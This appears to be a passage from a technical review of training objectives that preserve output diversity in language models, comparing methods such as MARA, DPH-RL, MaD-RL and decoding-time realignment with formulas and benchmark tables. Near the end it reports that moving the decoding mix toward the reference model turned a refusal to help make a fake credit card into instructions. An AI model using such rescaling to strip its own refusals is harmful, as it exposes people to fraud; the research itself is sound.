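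The new optimum is also the usual one raised to the power beta/w and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling whole answers from the usual optimum at temperature w/beta. This keeps the ranking of answers, whereas ordinary temperature sampling works token by token and can change which answer is most likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a DPO-style version of Soft Preference Learning, keeping beta at 0.1 and varying w/beta from 1 to 11. They compared it with an ordinary DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, using nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in all nine. In six, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics problems, it needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128 on the hard problems, but ordinary DPO did best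 on the easy and medium ones.

Keeping the ranking of individual answers doesn't limit the total probability of bad ones. Suppose a reference model has 1,000 good answers with a probability of about 0.001 each, and a trillion nonsensical ones with a combined probability of one in a million. At a beta of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 makes the nonsense even rarer. If w is increased to 0.2, the same gap leaves nonsense with 18% of the probability, because flattening slightly raises the probability of each of the trillion strings. Slocum and colleagues saw quality fall as w rose, but even at the highest setting their models didn't produce mostly nonsense. Training on a fixed set of ordinary answers may have kept the policy from giving nonsense as much probability as the optimum does.

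### Matching the raters

The preference-matching penalty of Xiao and colleagues removes the reference model from the objective. In the notation above, w is 1 and beta is 0, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r). If the reward model is accurate, each answer's probability equals the share of raters who would choose it. In the earlier question about income inequality, the policy would give the four options probabilities of 55, 20, 15 and 10%, however uneven the reference model was. The penalty removes the preference collapse described earlier, but it depends on well-calibrated rewards.

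It also removes the term that kept nonsense rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Together they will be more probable than a good answer unless nearly all of them score at least 108 points below it. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a conditional version for natural language. Slocum and colleagues note that this earlier work did not test the approach in a generative setting.

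### Making all good answers equally likely

MARA, the method that often kept both numbers in the "1 or 2" task, changes the rewards and leaves the KL penalty as it was. The developer sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the program picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every answer at or above the threshold then gets the reward

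r(z) + beta × log( reference(z) / reference(y) )

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels reference(y), so every good answer has the same weight, reference(z) × exp(r(z)/beta).

With a threshold of 0.8 and a beta of 0.1, the anchor in the four-answer example is B. C's reward rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and D's from 1 to 1.17. The optimal policy then gives B, C and D a probability of a third each and A almost none. D's higher original reward no longer makes it more likely than B or C, because reward differences above the threshold have no effect under MARA.

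GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model and counted the highest-scoring answers in each batch as good. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. To evaluate the results, they sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model.

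| Model | Training reward | Separate reward | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct ideas in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

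Both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on the separate reward, and their outputs had more varied wording and more distinct ideas. Neither version improved embedding distance, and the untrained model remained the most varied by that measure. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the separate reward and 0.25 for the number of ideas, so the evidence is stronger for the forward-KL version than for the reverse-KL version.

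MARA's main weakness is that it equalises the probabilities of individual answers rather than kinds of answer. If one solution method has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, the optimum uses the first method 99% of the time. A drug design test fits this concern. With 10,000 reward evaluations on one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 6,569. But MARA scored 59 on a measure of how many structurally separate groups the molecules formed, while the standard method scored 67. That difference is within the noise. The bonus may also favour long answers, since each extra token lowers the reference probability. At a beta of 0.01, a good answer that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor under the reference model gains one point of reward.

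### Replacing the reverse KL

DPH-RL, which Li and colleagues propose in *The Choice of Divergence*, replaces the reverse-KL penalty with another divergence from the reference model. One version uses the forward KL, estimated from stored reference answers. Training raises the probability of those answers, so the policy rehearses them even after it has stopped producing them itself. Another version uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both models with their average, M:

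JS = ½ KL(reference || M) + ½ KL(policy || M)

Estimating the JS divergence requires samples from both the stored answers and the current policy. The divergence penalizes a lost mode less than either KL does. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the policy drops one completely, the reverse KL is 0.69, the forward KL is infinite and the JS divergence is only 0.22. So any advantage of the JS version over a reverse-KL penalty is unlikely to come from a larger penalty for lost modes. It more plausibly comes from the stored answers, which supply examples that the policy no longer generates.

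*DyJR* (2026) compares several of these choices by their average accuracy on mathematics problems. Its own method applies a JS term to a buffer of recent answers instead of a fixed reference set.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 29.7% |
| Reverse KL, recent answers | 29.4% |
| DPH-RL with JS | 31.3% |
| JS, fixed reference | 31.7% |
| Forward KL, recent answers | 32.5% |
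| JS, recent answers (DyJR) | 34.1% |

When all three divergences were used with recent answers, accuracy differed by up to 4.7 points, so the choice of divergence had an effect in this setup. Keeping JS but changing the source of the answers made a difference of 2.4 points. The entropy bonus didn't help, perhaps because it rewards spread over wrong continuations as much as over right ones. The accuracy scores don't show how many solution methods each model kept.

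Changing the divergence may not prevent strategy collapse. The October 2026 theorem on collapse by Huang and colleagues covers JS penalties as well as KL ones. With JS, a large reward gap still concentrates the optimum because the divergence can't exceed ln 2. Moving all the probability to the best strategy therefore adds at most 0.69 × beta to the penalty. If every other strategy's reward is lower by at least some gap, their total share at the optimum is at most 0.69 × beta/gap. The formula for the forward-KL optimum gives a similar limit, beta/gap. With a beta of 0.04 and a gap of 0.5, the other strategies share less than 8% of the probability under either penalty.

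The theorem doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards, where any collapse has to come from training. Rehearsing stored answers can help with that kind of collapse, so the DPH-RL results don't contradict the theorem.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding a JS penalty to GRPO raised accuracy in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in three. A KL penalty raised accuracy in three, lowered it in one and left four unchanged. On the 2026 AIME competition problems, accuracy eventually collapsed with both penalties.

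Their alternative, Mesh Learning, requires another language model to name four strategies for each training problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each strategy as a prompt. For each strategy, the program measures how much the average log-probability of its correct answers has risen since training began. A penalty discourages this log-probability from rising faster for one strategy than for the others. With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning's accuracy on the AIME problems was 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO. Adding only the strategy prompts to GRPO left its accuracy at 43.3%, so the penalty was necessary for the gain. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems.

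### Aiming at the filtered model

With a 0-or-1 reward, a developer may want the filtered model itself. Reverse-KL training can't use it as a target, but forward-KL training can, as Dymetman points out, because the forward KL stays finite. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences between these extremes. A parameter, alpha, runs from 0 for the forward KL to 1 for the reverse KL, and any value below 1 gives a finite result. Apart from a constant factor, the reward for an answer is

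( filtered(y) / policy(y) )^(1 − alpha) − 1

with a cap to stop very rare answers from causing huge updates. A wrong answer always scores −1, because its filtered probability is zero. A correct answer scores more as it becomes rarer than it should be.

Suppose the filtered model uses three methods 75, 20 and 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the policy has drifted to 93, 6 and 1%. Ignoring the cap, the rewards are as follows:

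| Alpha | Common method | Less common | Rare | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | 2.33 | 4.00 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.83 | 1.24 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −1 |

At a low alpha, the policy gets most of its reward for restoring the lost methods. When alpha is near 1, the three methods score almost the same, and training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. If the policy could match the filtered model exactly, training with any alpha below 1 would produce the same policy. When it can't, lowering alpha tends to make the policy cover more of the correct answers but also make more errors.

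Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They measured precision as pass@1 and coverage as pass@256. Varying alpha produced a range of trade-offs between the two that the other methods did not improve on. Low values gave the best coverage of any method tested, and high values gave the best precision.

The method needs the reference model's success rate on each problem, since the filtered probability of a correct answer is its reference probability divided by that rate. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a developer can't estimate the rate from a few hundred samples. A correct proof that is rare among the reference model's correct proofs also stays rare in the target.

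### Stating the distribution

A developer who knows which mix of outputs is wanted can specify it directly. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, sample a group of answers to each prompt, sort them into categories and compare each category's share with a target share. Answers in under-represented categories get extra reward. The size of the adjustment depends on the divergence. Here are the values for a target of 20% when a category has 10 or 1 of 16 answers:

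| Divergence | Reward | 10 of 16 answers | 1 of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | target − share | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | target/share − 1 | −0.68 | 2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log(target/share) | −1.14 | 1.16 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log(average of target and share / share) | −0.21 | 0.37 |

The experiments used five natural languages for mathematics and five programming languages for code. Training for correctness alone shifted Qwen3-4B mostly to Chinese on one mathematics dataset, to Spanish on another and to Python for code. When the target was an equal share for each language, every MaD-RL run ended closer to it than any correctness-only run did. Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower with MaD-RL, partly because the model is better in some languages than in others.

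No divergence fitted the target best in every case. Forward KL fitted best in a simple choice task without a correctness reward, and reverse KL fitted best in five of the six combinations of dataset and target that included a correctness reward. This doesn't follow from the usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking. However, these divergences compare the shares of only a handful of categories, which a language model can adjust much more freely than the probability of every possible text.

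The method can't recover a category that is missing from the sample. If all 16 answers are in English, they all get the same adjustment, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's average. Some runs reduced a wanted category to less than 2% of answers. The original model almost always answered in English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples from all five categories.

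Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, also describe their method as distribution matching, but the target is the usual optimum. It builds on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. In this report's notation, the loss for one answer is

( log Z + log( policy(y)/reference(y) ) − r(y)/beta )²

The loss is zero for every answer only when the policy equals reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)/Z, as taking the exponential of the quantity in brackets shows. An earlier method, FlowRL, trained a small network to predict log Z. Replacing the network's predictions with random noise did not lower accuracy, so GFlowRL uses an average over the sampled group instead.

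The practical version also divides the log-ratio by the answer's length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this gives the same target as a beta 1,000 times smaller, so the default setting's nominal beta of 1/8 is effectively 1/8,000. If rewards are 0 or 1 and answers have similar lengths, a beta this small makes the target nearly identical to the filtered model. This may be why varying the nominal beta from 1 to 1/15 changed accuracy by less than two points.

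With Qwen2.5-7B, GFlowRL averaged 40.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. A language model rated the variety of its solutions at 3.9 out of 5, against 1.2 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe GRPO as maximising reward alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of including a reference model. A fairer test would train GRPO with a KL penalty that gives it the same optimum as GFlowRL.

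### Changing beta after training

Comparing several betas normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to approximate them all from a single trained model. If a model has reached its optimum at beta, its probability for an answer divided by the reference probability is exp(r/beta)/Z. Raising that ratio to a power λ gives the factor for a coefficient of beta/λ:

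optimum at beta/λ ∝ reference(y) × ( trained(y) / reference(y) )^λ

A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model and 2 gives the optimum for half the original beta. The reward model isn't needed, because the trained model's probabilities already contain the information.

Nobody can rescale the probabilities of all possible answers, so the method applies the formula one token at a time. Both models produce a logit for each possible next token, and the program samples from

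λ × trained logit + (1 − λ) × reference logit

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A λ of 0.5 gives 0.38 and 0.62, and a λ of 2 gives 0.90 and 0.10. For whole answers this is only an approximation, because it ignores how each token choice affects the rewards of the possible continuations.

In one demonstration, the prompt asked for help making a fake credit card. At a λ of 0 the output gave instructions, at 1 it was a refusal, and at 10 the refusal had begun to lose coherence. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so the researchers suggest using the method to find a promising beta and then retraining only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to match the mixed token probabilities.

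The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, so the method can't undo a collapse that training caused. Suppose two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 95% and 5%, and training has reduced the second answer's probability to 0.01%. At the optimum for any beta, it would still be 5%, but mixing the models with a λ of 0.5 raises it only to 0.23%. A sweep over λ therefore shows weaker or stronger versions of this training run, which may differ from a new run at another beta.

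### When the reference model lacks the target

Several of these objectives lower the KL barrier to a rare behaviour. With a beta of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, raising the entropy weight to 0.2 increases the probability of a one-in-a-million target from 2% to 13%. The reward gap needed to reach 50% is still 1.4. MARA can make the target as likely as a common answer only if the common answer also passes the threshold. If the target alone passes, it becomes its own anchor and its reward doesn't change.

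Decoding-time realignment can amplify a small gain. If training has raised the target's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, a λ of 2 raises it to about one in 100.

None of these changes to the reward or penalty makes a policy sample the target at the start of training. Fine-tuning on examples does, as in MaD-RL. The strategy prompts in Mesh Learning might too, if one of them leads the policy to the target.

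| Method | What it preserves | What it needs to know | Does it help when the reference model lacks the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | A flattened version of the reference proportions | A suitable entropy weight | It can lower the barrier, but the policy must still sample the target |
| Preference matching | The raters' proportions | Calibrated rewards and a way to exclude nonsense | It removes the barrier, but the policy must still sample the target |
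| MARA | Equal probability for individual good answers | A reward threshold | Only if a common answer also passes and the policy samples the target |
| DPH-RL | The reference model's range of answers | Stored reference answers | No |
| Mesh Learning | Balanced growth across strategies | A list of strategies for each problem | Possibly, if a strategy prompt produces it |
| Alpha-divergence training | The reference proportions of correct answers | A checker and the reference model's success rate | No |
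| MaD-RL | The proportions that the developer states | Categories and target shares | Only after fine-tuning on examples |
| GFlowRL | Roughly the same proportions as the usual optimum | Nothing beyond the usual reward and reference model | No |
| Decoding-time realignment | The trained model's behaviour, mixed with the reference model's | Token probabilities from both models | Only if training has already made the target more likely |
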